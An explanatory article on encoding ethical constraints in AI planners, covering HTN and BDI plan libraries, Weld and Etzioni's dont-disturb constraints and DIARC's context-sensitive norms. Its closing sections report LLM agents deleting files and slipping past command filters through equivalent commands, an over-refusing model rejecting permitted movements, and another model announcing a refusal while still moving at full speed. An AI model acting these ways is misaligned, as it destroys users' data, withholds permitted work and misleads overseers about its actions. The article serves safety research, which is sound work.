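# Representing ethical constraints as properties of actions in AI planning systems

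## Actions, plan libraries and where a moral judgement can be written down

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning system, or planner, receives a description of the current situation, a goal, and a set of actions a machine can carry out. It then searches for a sequence of those actions that leads from the situation to the goal. The field began around 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) lists freight logistics, a NASA deep-space mission and the game of bridge among the later uses of planning.

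A standard planner will use any action that helps to reach the goal, including one that hurts somebody, because its descriptions of actions don't record whether they cause harm. One remedy is to mark actions as, for example, forbidden, bad to a certain degree, or allowed but with a high penalty. Any such mark is a *moral label*. Where a label can go depends on what the planner stores about the world and about its own actions.

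### States, actions and plans

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, usually a set of facts that hold. Aiello and Georgievski use the example of a person, a door and a set of keys. Each state is described by three yes-or-no facts, namely whether the person is inside, whether the door is locked and whether the person has the keys, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states. At the start, the person is inside without the keys, and the door is locked. The goal is to be outside with the keys.

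An *action* is a step that the system can execute directly. Its *precondition* is what must be true before the action can happen, and its *effect* is what the action makes true or false. Unlocking the door has the precondition that the door is locked and the person has the keys, and its effect is that the door is no longer locked. An action is written as three sets of facts, *pre*, *add* and *del*. The planner may apply it in a state *s* if *s* contains everything in *pre*. The new state is (*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*, which removes the facts in *del*, adds those in *add* and leaves the rest unchanged. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is applied, that ends in a state where the goal holds. Here the plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave.

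In the lecture notes' example, the only precondition for leaving is that the person is inside, so the two-step plan "get the keys, leave" also passes the formal test, even though the door is still locked. Any human reader fills in the missing condition without noticing, but a planner cannot, and it likewise cannot apply a moral condition that nobody wrote down.

This way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute built in 1971 for the robot Shakey. Classical planning, which grew out of it, assumes that the planner has the complete initial state, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes except through the actions. Designers write actions with parameters, as in *load(truck, container, location)*, and the planner fills these in. With 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, this single action has 45 million versions.

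### Two kinds of plan library

Searching through combinations of single actions takes a lot of computation, and is often pointless when people already know how to do the job. A *plan library* stores that knowledge as actions and ready-made recipes. Two traditions have organised such libraries in rather similar ways.

The older is hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which dates from a 1975 planner called NOAH. It adds *compound tasks*, which the system cannot execute directly and must break down into smaller ones, and *methods*, each a stored recipe for breaking down one compound task. Kvarnström (2018), in *Domain-Configurable Planning*, uses the example of travelling from one place to another. One method is to walk. Another is to get a taxi, ride it and pay the driver. A third is to buy a plane ticket, travel to the airport, fly, and travel on from the other airport. The two shorter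 journeys are also compound tasks and need their own methods. The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only actions remain. A *subplan* is the part of the finished plan that carries out one task, such as getting to the airport.

An HTN planner therefore differs from a classical one in its aim, which is to perform the given tasks. *An Introduction to Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Bercher and Höller, 2018) stresses that the planner may not add actions that no method provides for. The paper also lists benefits for designers, including ways to build in expert procedure and to explain plans at several levels of detail. However, the planner depends on whoever writes its methods. In 2000 the International Planning Competition disqualified an HTN planner, SHOP, because its hand-written domain knowledge led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems.

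In the simplest HTN algorithm, once the planner has replaced a task with its subtasks, it discards the record of where those subtasks came from. Kvarnström points out that an implementation could keep this record, but the algorithm does not need it again.

The other tradition, belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on practical reasoning. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes beliefs as the agent's stored information about its surroundings, desires or goals as states of affairs to achieve, and intentions as commitments to particular goals, together with the plans under way for them. The plan library consists of plan-rules. Each has a trigger (the event that makes the rule relevant), a context condition (the beliefs that must hold for the rule to apply) and a body of steps. The agent repeatedly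 takes in new events, updates its beliefs, picks a plan from the library for an event and executes the next step. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) repeats a stock example, a plan "makeTea" with the trigger "thirsty".

Plan-rules serve much the same purpose as methods, but they are applied at a different time. An HTN planner compares the consequences of different recipes before anything happens, while a BDI agent refines its tasks as it acts (de Silva, 2018). *HTN Acting* gives the example of a Mars rover that has to get soil data to its lander and also process its camera images. Driving to the lander and processing the images each run the battery down to "low", and neither can start on a low battery. If the rover begins with the delivery on a full battery, it will pick the method that has it drive, and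 the images must then wait for a recharge. A planner that looks ahead could process the images first and then send the data by radio, which is the method for a low battery, though the soil sample would stay on the rover.

The same difference affects when moral labels are applied. A planner can reject a plan with a forbidden fifth step before the machine takes the first, whereas a BDI agent may have already carried out four steps when it selects a recipe for the fifth.

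### An invented library with an injection in it

The following plan library is invented and much too simple for a real ward. It includes an action in which a care robot injects a patient with a sedative, and this action appears in methods for two different compound tasks.

```
action  inject(patient, sedative)
  pre     robot is beside patient; robot holds sedative
  effect  patient is sedated; robot no longer holds sedative

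task    prepare the patient for a procedure
method  prepare-by-sedation
  if      a procedure is due for patient
  do      fetch(sedative); go-to(patient);
          inject(patient, sedative); take-to-theatre(patient)

task    keep the ward quiet
method  quiet-by-talking
  if      patient is noisy
  do      go-to(patient); talk-to(patient)
method  quiet-by-sedation
  if      patient is noisy
  do      fetch(sedative); go-to(patient);
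          inject(patient, sedative)
```

A BDI agent could hold the same recipes. In AgentSpeak, an abstract programming language for such agents, a plan consists of a goal, some guard conditions and a sequence of actions, in the general form that *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) sets out. The last method above would then read:

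```
+!keep_quiet : noisy(Patient)
  <- fetch(sedative); go_to(Patient); inject(Patient, sedative).
```

An HTN planner given the task of keeping the ward quiet when one patient is noisy finds two acceptable methods, talking to the patient and giving an injection. Nothing in the library ranks talking above the injection. A planner that favours short plans will choose talking, but only because talking happens to take two steps and the injection three. If talking took five steps, the planner would choose the injection.

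### Six places for the judgement

Suppose the designer wants to record that there is something wrong with injecting people. The judgement can go in at least six places.

| Where the judgement sits | What it looks like for *inject* |
|---|---|
| On the action's name | *inject* is bad, or as a number, *u(inject) = −1* |
| In its precondition | *inject* also requires *patient has consented* |
| On its effect | *u(patient is sedated) = −1* |
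| In its cost | *cost(inject) = 50*, where any other action costs 1 |
| On the method that contains it | *quiet-by-sedation* carries the note *dignity: −20* |
| On the finished plan | Reject any plan with *inject(patient)* and no later *take-to-theatre(patient)* |

These six options express different rules. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) deliberately separate the first and the third. Their planner has one set of moral values for actions and another for facts, and the two need not agree. A mark on the action's name is used by what this literature calls the deontological principle, which permits a plan only if none of its actions is bad in itself. With *u(inject) = −1*, the principle rules out every plan that includes the injection, whether or not the plan also includes surgery. A mark on the effect also covers other ways of causing it, such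 as a sleeping pill in the patient's tea. However, Lindner and colleagues compute the moral value of a plan's consequences from the facts that hold in its final state, so the effect doesn't count if the patient has woken up by then, unless the designer arranges for the fact to persist.

A precondition is a *hard constraint*, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. Designers may not expect that, if consent is missing, a classical planner will search its library for any action that produces consent, which might be asking the patient or pestering them. An HTN planner cannot add such a step by itself, so the method fails unless it already includes asking.

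Action costs work as *soft constraints*, which a plan may break by accepting a higher total cost. *Moral Rebel Agents*, by Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), represents exposure to hazard both with and without a cost. Its agents, which run in an HTN framework, drive a rescue vehicle across a grid with hazardous cells. The utilitarian agent adds 100 for each rescued victim and subtracts 1 for each unit of exposure, so one rescue offsets 100 units of exposure. The deontic agent uses no such weights. It compares the state that its next action would produce with the states that other available actions would produce, and switches if one of them is preferable because it avoids the hazard. In the worked example, the utilitarian agent drives through the hazardous cells and the deontic agent goes round them.

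Annotating the method can distinguish the two uses of the injection, since *prepare-by-sedation* and *quiet-by-sedation* are different entries in the library. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues use this approach for a BDI agent that orders meals for an elderly person. They annotate its plans with a number for each of several values, such as health and wealth.

The last place in the table is the plan as a whole. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes "governors", separate modules that check an agent's plan against fixed rules and either allow or block it. Anyone who cares about consequences has good reason to judge at this level. Lindner and colleagues observe that a step-by-step test would rule out an action that makes things worse for a while, even if a much better outcome depends on it. An example is an injection that hurts now but makes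 a later operation possible.

### Why designers reach for the action

Labels on actions take little computation to check. For a plan of *n* steps, the deontological test looks up *n* numbers. The utilitarian test of Lindner and colleagues requires checking whether any reachable state is better than the plan's final state, and thirty yes-or-no facts are enough for more than a billion states. Labels are also reusable. A designer who marks *inject* once doesn't have to mark it again when someone adds a new goal, and one mark on *load* would cover all 45 million versions of that action. Labels are also easy for people to read. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), the explanation for why a plan that involves lying fails the deontological test is simply *Bad(lying)*. This readability has limits in practice. *Principles2Plan* (2025) presents a system in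 which a language model drafts ethical rules with positive or negative features, such as dishonesty, and experts in the field of application review and rank them. The experts must still check code in an extension of PDDL, the standard planning language, as the last step, and the paper acknowledges that most of the intended users are unlikely to have the technical knowledge to do this.

These advantages come with two difficulties. The first is that whether an action is acceptable can depend on the subplan it belongs to. The same injection may be acceptable before an operation and wrong as a way to get a quiet ward, yet a mark on *inject* is the same in both cases, and by the time the simple HTN algorithm reaches the injection, it has discarded the record of which task the injection serves. Bordini and colleagues describe the general problem for BDI libraries, where a subgoal may need different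 handling depending on the top-level goal behind it. The second difficulty is that a label such as −1 depends on the standard of whoever chose it. Nallur finds no consensus among implementers on which ethical theory suits any given domain, and Cranefield and colleagues start from research in which people share a common set of values but rank them differently. A patient, a night nurse and a hospital lawyer could therefore each have good grounds for a different number.

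## A software agent told what not to disturb (Weld and Etzioni, 1994)

One early proposal for keeping a planner from doing harm restricted the effects of actions rather than labelling the actions themselves. It came from Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington who were working on a "softbot" (software robot) that carried out requests through a UNIX shell and the early internet. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how the softbot's planner searches a library of actions, such as file commands and address look-ups, and assembles a plan for the user's stated goal. Several plans may reach the same goal with very different side effects. If a user asks the softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent, deleting the only copy of somebody's paper may well achieve that.

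*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. His Second Law requires the robot to obey orders unless they conflict with the First. Weld and Etzioni kept this priority of safety over orders, but replaced the broad word "harm" with two kinds of constraint that a classical planner can check, *dont-disturb* and *restore*.

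### Two constraints and their priority

A dont-disturb constraint contains a logical sentence *C*. The paper's main example protects files with no backup on tape:

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

The sign ∨ means "or", and *f* can be any file, so the sentence has one instance for each file. The instance for paper.tex is "paper.tex is on tape, or paper.tex exists as a file". It is false only when the file is gone and no copy is on tape.

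Let *W*₀ be the starting state and *W*₁, …, *W*ₙ the states after each of the plan's *n* actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every instance of *C* and every step *j* from 1 to *n*,

if the instance holds in *W*₀, then it holds in *W*ⱼ.

The agent therefore has to avoid new violations, but it doesn't have to repair old ones. Suppose *C* requires that no one else can read the files of a user called Gore. If others can already read one of them at the start, the agent may leave it that way. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter kind of rule, under which a forbidden condition must be false throughout the plan. Under that rule, no plan would be valid if even one of the files were readable at the start.

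Sometimes it is enough for the agent to clean up after itself. To search old mail, it may have to uncompress some files, and restore(*compressed(f)*) tells it to compress them again afterwards. For a goal *G*, the plan satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every instance of *C*,

if the instance holds in *W*₀, then it holds in *W*ₙ, or *G* implies that it is false.

This constraint applies only to the final state, and it does not cover changes the user asks for. If the goal is to have a certain file uncompressed, the agent leaves it uncompressed.

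Dont-disturb takes priority over goals, and goals take priority over restore. In the terms used so far, dont-disturb is a hard constraint. If the softbot can free space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the request. Restore is a soft constraint, and the softbot plans for it last. It first finds a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, ignoring restore. Then it goes through the actions in that plan, adds a clean-up goal for each mess, and tries to extend the plan. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next.

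This procedure can miss a tidy plan. If two commands would achieve the user's goal and the planner picks one that leaves a mess no action can clean up, it doesn't go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni could have made it go back, but it might then have had to search through every way of reaching the goal. They found no need for this in the cases they looked at, largely because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. For example, compressing a file undoes uncompressing it. Deletion can't be reversed, which is a good reason to put it under the stronger constraint.

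The timing of the check matters too. The tape example reappears in the manual for an early version of the planning language, *PDDL*, but there a plan may violate a safety constraint on the way as long as the constraint is true again at the end. An agent could then open Gore's private files to everyone for an hour and close them again. Dont-disturb rules this out, because it applies after every step. (The later do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues also accepts harm that the plan repairs before it ends.)

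### Deleting paper.tex

Suppose paper.tex exists, there is no copy on tape, and the user wants more free disk space. The planner works backwards from the goal, so it looks for an action that frees space and finds *rm paper.tex*, the UNIX command that deletes the file. One effect of this action is ¬*isa(paper.tex, file)*, where ¬ means "not".

Before adding the action, the planner compares each of its effects with each constraint, using a function called *violation*. The planner may not know yet what else will be true when the action runs, because it hasn't chosen the earlier steps. The function therefore returns "false" if no conflict is possible, "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint, and otherwise the condition under which it does. For an effect ¬*P* and a constraint *P* ∨ *Q*, the condition is ¬*Q*, since losing *P* does no damage while *Q* still holds. For *rm paper.tex* it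 is

¬*written.to.tape(paper.tex)*.

So the deletion breaks the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner now has four possible repairs.

It can *disavow* the problem if the threatening effect was already true at the start, since the action then makes nothing worse. This fails here because paper.tex exists at the start.

If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can *confront* it by making sure the condition is false when the action runs. For instance, a copy command destroys an older file only if that file already has the new copy's name, so the planner can make sure the name is free. But *rm* removes its target unconditionally, so the planner cannot confront that effect.

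To *evade* the problem, the planner leaves the effect unchanged and makes the other half of the "or" true. It works out what must be true before the deletion for paper.tex to be on tape afterward. Deleting a file from the disk doesn't change the tape, so the copy must already be there. The planner adds this as a subgoal and looks for an action that achieves it, in this case archiving the file.

Finally, the agent can *refuse* to add the action and look for another way to free space, such as deleting a file that is already on tape. It turns down the user's request only when every other way of satisfying it has failed.

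Only evading and refusing remain. If the planner evades, the plan is to archive paper.tex and then delete it:

| | File exists | Copy on tape | "On tape or exists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | true |
| After archiving | yes | yes | true |
| After deleting | no | yes | true |
| Deleting without archiving | no | no | **false** |

The constraint also applies to actions that nobody would think to mark as deletions. If the agent later considers wiping the tape, the *violation* function returns ¬*isa(paper.tex, file)*, which is now true, so the planner must either restore the file to the disk first or leave the tape alone.

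### Consistency, cost and the case against a utility function

Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because in a world that only the agent changes, the agent can comply by doing nothing. Rules that require something to be true at a certain time can contradict each other, and no algorithm can always detect whether they do when the rules are in first-order logic. Weld and Etzioni even accept dont-disturb(*P* ∧ ¬*P*), where ∧ means "and", and read it as an order not to change whether *P* is true. Under their literal definition, however, this constraint has no effect, because a contradiction never holds at the start. The two constraints dont-disturb(*P*) and dont-disturb(¬*P*) together express what they intend. Consistency doesn't guarantee that the agent can do what its user asks, since an agent under both constraints can never change *P*.

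A single check is fast, and its time grows with *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of effects of the action and *c* is the number of elementary statements in the constraint once it is in a standard form. The tape constraint has two such statements, so checking the one effect of *rm* discussed above takes about two comparisons. The time for the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed up the planner, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or never stop.

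Weld and Etzioni considered instead giving the agent a utility function, which ranks states of the world from better to worse, but objected on computational grounds. An agent with a utility function usually looks for the best plan, and in the worst case it must examine every plan to find it, whereas an agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule. Weld and Etzioni also rejected having the agent prove in a general logic of time that each action is harmless, because the computation would be intractable.

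Weld and Etzioni concede that constraints can express less. Dont-disturb cannot represent the judgement that losing a trivial file is better than missing an important deadline, and they leave open how to handle such trade-offs without heavy computation. The same problem arises with resources that a task legitimately uses up. An agent could be told to consume as little as possible, but to find the plan that uses the least, it may again have to compare every possible plan.

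### Why a fixed label on "delete" fails

In the example, *rm paper.tex* is harmful before the backup and harmless after it, although the action's name and its effect on the disk are the same both times. Any fixed label for *rm* is therefore wrong in one of the two cases. If a designer marks it as bad, the planner cannot use it to free space even after the backup. If the designer marks it as acceptable, the planner may destroy the only copy.

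Coding agents based on language models have since run into the same difficulty. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of such agents misusing files. In 52 of them, part of the cause was a filter that checked a command's text but not its effect. A filter that blocks *rm* still allows *unlink*, *find -delete* and Python's *os.remove*, which also delete files. Attackers have also used the arguments of approved commands to write files or run their own code. The 1994 scenario has occurred too. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) groups rewordings of harmless requests to computer-using agents by the trouble they cause. In one group, which contains 100 of the rewordings (22.9 per cent), mentions of tidying up or a shortage of space lead to destructive deletion.

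The same method handles part of the care robot's problem from the invented library. A designer could write dont-disturb(¬*sedated(p)* ∨ *procedure-today(p)*), so that the robot may sedate only patients who have a procedure that day. This would block most injections given to keep the ward quiet. However, it would allow one at noon for a noisy patient whose operation is at four, because the constraint refers to the state of the world, while the objection is to the purpose of the injection. If the library contains an action for booking procedures, the planner may also evade the constraint by booking one for a noisy patient in order to sedate them. Evading is useful when it leads the agent to make a backup, but the designer has to make sure that the agent cannot create a false justification for an action.

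### What the agent has to know

The definitions rest on the assumptions of classical planning, including that the agent has complete knowledge of the starting state and that only the agent changes the world. Neither held for the softbot. When asked to send a memo to "Mitchell at CMU", it could not assume that the one Mitchell it had on record was the only one at the university, so it had to look the name up. Other people were also changing files and machines while it worked. If somebody reuses the backup tape between archiving and deletion, the plan destroys the last copy even though it passed every test. In July 1994, Etzioni and Weld described their safety ideas as preliminary and not yet implemented.

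Somebody must also list every effect of every action by hand, because Weld and Etzioni excluded general rules from which the planner could derive further effects. They call this restriction standard but unpalatable. If a user edits paper.tex after the backup, the tape holds an old version, but *written.to.tape(paper.tex)* stays true unless the designer made the editing action cancel it. If it stays true, nothing would stop the planner from deleting the new version.

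Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, took up the problem for agents that learn, and whose plans therefore change after the designer has checked them. Her agents recheck their plans after each change, unless she had proved that that type of change preserves the required property. One of her sample properties is "Never delete a user's file", which is easy to test but ignores whether the file has a backup. Pynadath and Tambe (2001), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, used Markov decision processes, a framework in which actions have uncertain outcomes. They added constraints that forbid or require certain behaviour, and applied the approach to teams of agents working with people.

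*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner meant to work without a list of things to protect. It can minimise all changes that are not part of the goal, or count how many of other agents' goals a plan makes unreachable. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the animals nearby cannot cross the oil. The direct route blocks three of the animals' goals, while a route on which the truck cleans up some of the oil blocks one. In the experiments, planning this way took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. The planner also still needs a description of the world that includes the relevant facts. If the description has no fact for "the vase is broken", the planner cannot avoid breaking the vase. Zhong and colleagues avoid this dependence for files by observing what a command does. Their file system holds back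 an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

Weld and Etzioni did little about the half of the First Law that concerns inaction. They suggest specifying in each constraint whose violations the agent should prevent, such as its own, those of a user called Sam, or everyone's. But they expect people to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might tidy up while Sam is still working, or neglect useful work because it is always looking for dangers to prevent.

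Weld and Etzioni mention disagreement about harm only in passing, as an objection to building safe reactions directly into an agent. Somebody would have to re-engineer such an agent for each user with a different notion of harm, whereas with dont-disturb constraints, replacing the list would be enough. This works for one user at a time, but two people who share a disk may disagree about the same files. One may regard old drafts as clutter, while the other may want every draft backed up to tape before it is deleted. Their combined list is consistent, as any list of dont-disturb constraints is, but an agent that obeys it will always follow the more protective user's preference.

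## A robot with forbidden actions, and then with forbidden actions in context (DIARC, 2015 to 2021)

The simplest moral label is a list of things the machine must never do. DIARC, a robot architecture from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University, once used such a list. DIARC has separate software components for functions such as speech, vision and movement, and one of them, the goal manager, selects the robot's actions. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) presented a first system that could carry out actions and detect some norm violations. A *norm* here is a rule that forbids, permits or requires an action or state in a given context. The early goal manager ignored context. It held a list of forbidden actions and states, and it never took a listed action or one known to cause a listed state directly.

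### What a list can and cannot do

A list is easy to check, and an entry for a state, such as "patient is sedated", covers every action recorded as having that effect. The list doesn't cover indirect causes, so the care robot from the invented library could still leave sleeping pills where a confused patient will find them.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz works through what happens when a designer adds a set of impermissible actions, *ImpAct*, to an ordinary decision rule:

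in situation *S*, if *A* ∉ *ImpAct*, do *A*.

The robot no longer does *A*, but it may now do nothing, which can also be wrong. The designer can add "no action" to the set of forbidden actions and have the robot pick the best action that remains. But if every option is in the set, including inaction, no action remains to pick, and the robot stands still, which is forbidden. It could instead fall back on the option with the highest utility, but that is only safe if the utilities reflect how serious each wrong is, because the set records only which actions are forbidden.

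Scheutz's example is a care robot that must consult a remote supervisor before it gives any medication. A patient in terrible pain asks for a painkiller that would be harmless, but the connection is down. The robot must either break the rule or let the patient suffer needlessly. The 2015 system was designed to consult a separate ethical reasoner in such dilemmas and to record the robot's actions so that the robot could justify them afterwards. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Kollingbaum and Norman's Normative Agent Architecture, an extension of BDI agents, instead labels forbidden actions but leaves them available, so an agent can deliberately violate a norm when norms conflict.

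DIARC also had a more flexible test for orders. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions for accepting one. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, have an obligation to the speaker because of its social role, and violate no norm by doing it. The last condition uses rules instead of a list of forbidden actions. Under these rules, the robot may decline any goal that might harm an agent, including itself. In a demonstration, a small humanoid robot refused to walk forward because its sonar detected no support ahead. It walked after the person promised to catch it, because the promise counted as an exception to the rule about edges. Briggs and Scheutz give no rule for deciding whether to believe such a promise.

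This test flagged a command only if the robot's immediate action would break a norm, and it could not detect on its own when the robot had entered a context where other norms applied.

### From a context to a constraint on every state

Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, addressed both limits by connecting DIARC's goal manager to a planner and to a system that recognises places. They write a norm as

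*C* ⟹ *op*(*x*).

Here *x* stands for the actions or states that the norm is about, and *op* is the verdict on them: forbidden, permitted or obligated. The verdict applies only while the context *C* holds, and *C* is a logical expression about the facts in a state. The planner needs constraints, so they translate two of the three kinds of norm:

*C* ⟹ forbidden(*x*) becomes: for every step *k*, ¬(*C*⟨*k*⟩ ∧ *x*⟨*k*⟩)

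*C* ⟹ obligated(*x*) becomes: for every step *k*, ¬(*C*⟨*k*⟩ ∧ ¬*x*⟨*k*⟩)

The first line means that the context and the forbidden thing never hold at the same step. "Permitted" has no translation, presumably because a permission rules nothing out. As a result, a permission cannot override a ban. If the robot may not take pictures in a washroom except to document a burst pipe, somebody has to write the exception into *C*.

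The facts in a state don't normally include what the robot has done, so a ban on an action needs one more step. DIARC automatically gives every action the effect of having been done. The action *grasp(x)* gets the effect *did-grasp(x)*, and a designer may add others, such as *holding(x)*. A ban on an action then becomes a ban on certain states in which its "did" fact is true. In PDDL3, a version of the standard planning language that can express conditions on a whole plan, the ban on pictures in the washroom reads:

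```
(and (always (or (not (did-takepicture))
                 (not (in washroom)))))
```

This is a hard constraint on the finished plan, although its author would probably think of it as a label on the action.

The planner converts the starting state, the goal, the preconditions and effects of the actions, and the norms at each step into a single logical formula. A solver then looks for a way to make the whole formula true, and any solution is a plan. Every plan the planner returns therefore obeys the norms it was given.

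If there is no solution, the solver returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a minimal set of requirements that cannot all be met together. These may include goals, norms and preconditions. Suppose the goal requires a picture, the robot is in the washroom, and a norm forbids taking pictures there. All three belong in the core, because dropping any one removes the conflict. A core that contains a norm is more useful than a report that no plan exists, because it shows that the robot is refusing on moral grounds and not because it lacks the ability. But a problem can have several cores. If the robot's camera is also broken, the solver may return only the conflict between the goal and the broken camera, and the user will not learn of the norm until the camera is repaired.

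### Reporting who is in the room

Jackson and colleagues tried the system in one scenario, set in a university building with a corridor, a lab, a washroom and a study room. In each of these four places, a person orders the robot to report who is there. The robot must first make a noise to get people's attention, then take a picture, before it can report. The only norm is the ban on pictures in the washroom.

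In the corridor, the lab and the study room, the planner returned the three actions in order. In the washroom, it returned a core showing that taking a picture is incompatible with being there.

The example also shows why the planner has to look ahead. Making a noise in the washroom breaks no norm, so a robot that chose one permitted action at a time could make the noise before reaching the forbidden step of taking the picture. The planner rejects the order before the robot makes the noise.

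Jackson and colleagues tested the system in a demonstration, using sensor data collected beforehand to avoid gatherings of students during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system made plans but did not execute them, and it could not yet turn a core into a spoken refusal. They give no error rates for the whole system or for recognising places in this building, which the robot does by measuring the three-dimensional shape of its surroundings with a laser scanner. Recognition errors matter because the planner applies the norms for whichever place it is told the robot is in. If the robot mistakes the washroom for the corridor, the planner will return a plan that includes taking a picture there, and that plan will satisfy every formula.

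### A fact that stays true too long

The "did" facts cause another problem. In classical planning, a fact stays true until an action makes it false, and Jackson and colleagues describe nothing that resets *did-takepicture*. The following example is an inference from their published formula, and their scenario did not test it. Suppose the planner also has an action for moving between rooms, and the robot is ordered to report who is in the corridor and then deliver soap to the washroom.

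| | Place | *did-takepicture* | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | corridor | false | satisfied |
| After the noise | corridor | false | satisfied |
| After the picture | corridor | true | satisfied |
| After reporting | corridor | true | satisfied |
| After entering the washroom | washroom | true | **violated** |

The planner must reject the plan even though the robot never takes a picture in the washroom. The robot could deliver the soap first and report on the corridor afterwards, but if the order of the tasks is fixed, it has no plan.

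The same fact can also allow a plan that reports on the wrong room, because it records that the robot took a picture but not where. If the planner had an action for moving, a robot told to report the occupants of the washroom could drive into the corridor, take a picture there and report. That plan would satisfy both the norm and the formal goal, even though the picture would show the wrong room. The planner found no plan when the robot was in the washroom, so it probably had no action for leaving.

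Obligations are odd in another way. If a norm obliges the robot to greet people whenever it is in a patient's room, *did-greet* must already be true in the first state in which the robot is in the room, so it has to greet the patient from the corridor. That one greeting then satisfies the norm for every room in the plan.

The word *always* also covers the starting state. If a norm forbids being in the lab at night and the robot is still there at nightfall, every plan violates the norm at step 0, including the plan to leave. The avoid conditions of Steinmetz and colleagues have the same effect.

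Designers could repair the washroom norm by adding the place to the record, as in *did-takepicture-in(washroom)*. They could more simply add a precondition to *take-picture* that the robot not be in the washroom, which has exactly the intended meaning. But separate norms let operators write all the norms in one place, which helps because DIARC's components supply their own actions and can join or leave while the robot is running. Separate norms also let the robot distinguish a moral obstacle from a physical one when it explains a refusal, while a core made up only of preconditions would mix the two.

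### Purpose, consent and newer kinds of context

In principle, *C* can mention any fact available to the planner, but in the 2021 system the only context the robot sensed for its norms was its location, chosen from a set of predefined labels. Location can't distinguish the care robot's two injections, because the robot gives both at the patient's bedside. They differ in their parent task, which a laser scanner can't detect. It can't detect consent either, so someone would have to enter that as a fact.

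*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, gives an example in which the place and the action stay the same, but the wording of the request changes what it implies about permission. A contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence. If the contractor had asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have taken this as implying consent.

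In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) also describe a norm by a context, a behaviour and a verdict, but they attach each norm to the person who stated it. In their example, a woman called Karli tells an AI agent what it may do with her medical information. If she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes, the context is that he is her husband, and the behaviour specifies the information and the recipient. The agent checks her norms as a precondition of a plan, and their demonstration uses an HTN plan. For sensitive acts, the agent assumes that whatever she has not permitted is forbidden.

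Later statements can change earlier ones, so Karli can add an exception without anyone rewriting the original ban. The rules favour secrecy. If she forbids telling her husband about her prescriptions, the ban still applies after she gives a general permission to share her records. But if she first tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children and later forbids sharing her medical records, the agent stops telling the children too. If she did not mean that, she would have to repeat the permission. Olson and colleagues also treat obligations only as permissions. "You must tell my children" lets the agent tell them if a plan to do so comes up, but does not make the agent form such a plan.

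In both systems, people state the norms. *EvoPlan* (2026) instead uses logs of earlier robot operation to derive unstated norms, such as stopping at red lights or keeping a polite distance from people. It combines these norms into one constraint on the robot's movement. During execution, a monitor keeps checking measurements against this constraint, so it can detect violations that a check of the plan alone would miss and trigger replanning.

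A human controller can also decide how strictly the robot follows norms. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes a simulated mining robot that must collect gold, silver and iron in that order. In "risky" mode, it ignores the required order and the danger of each location, and so finds the shortest plan. The controller can switch modes during a task, for instance in an emergency.

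Another approach is to have a language model judge whether an action is allowed. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a model receives an instruction, a description of the context, an image and a set of written rules. It reports whether the instruction breaks a rule, explains why, and suggests a fix, such as moving a knife away from somebody's fingers. An image can show much more than a place label, but a model's judgement lacks a solver's guarantee. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested older language models as controllers of a humanoid robot in 40 sessions of 100 turns each. Even the most compliant models occasionally broke a rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused too often, on average 13.6 times per session, typically by rejecting a movement that the rules allowed at reduced speed. GPT-4o-mini sometimes announced a refusal while the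 robot moved at the full speed requested.

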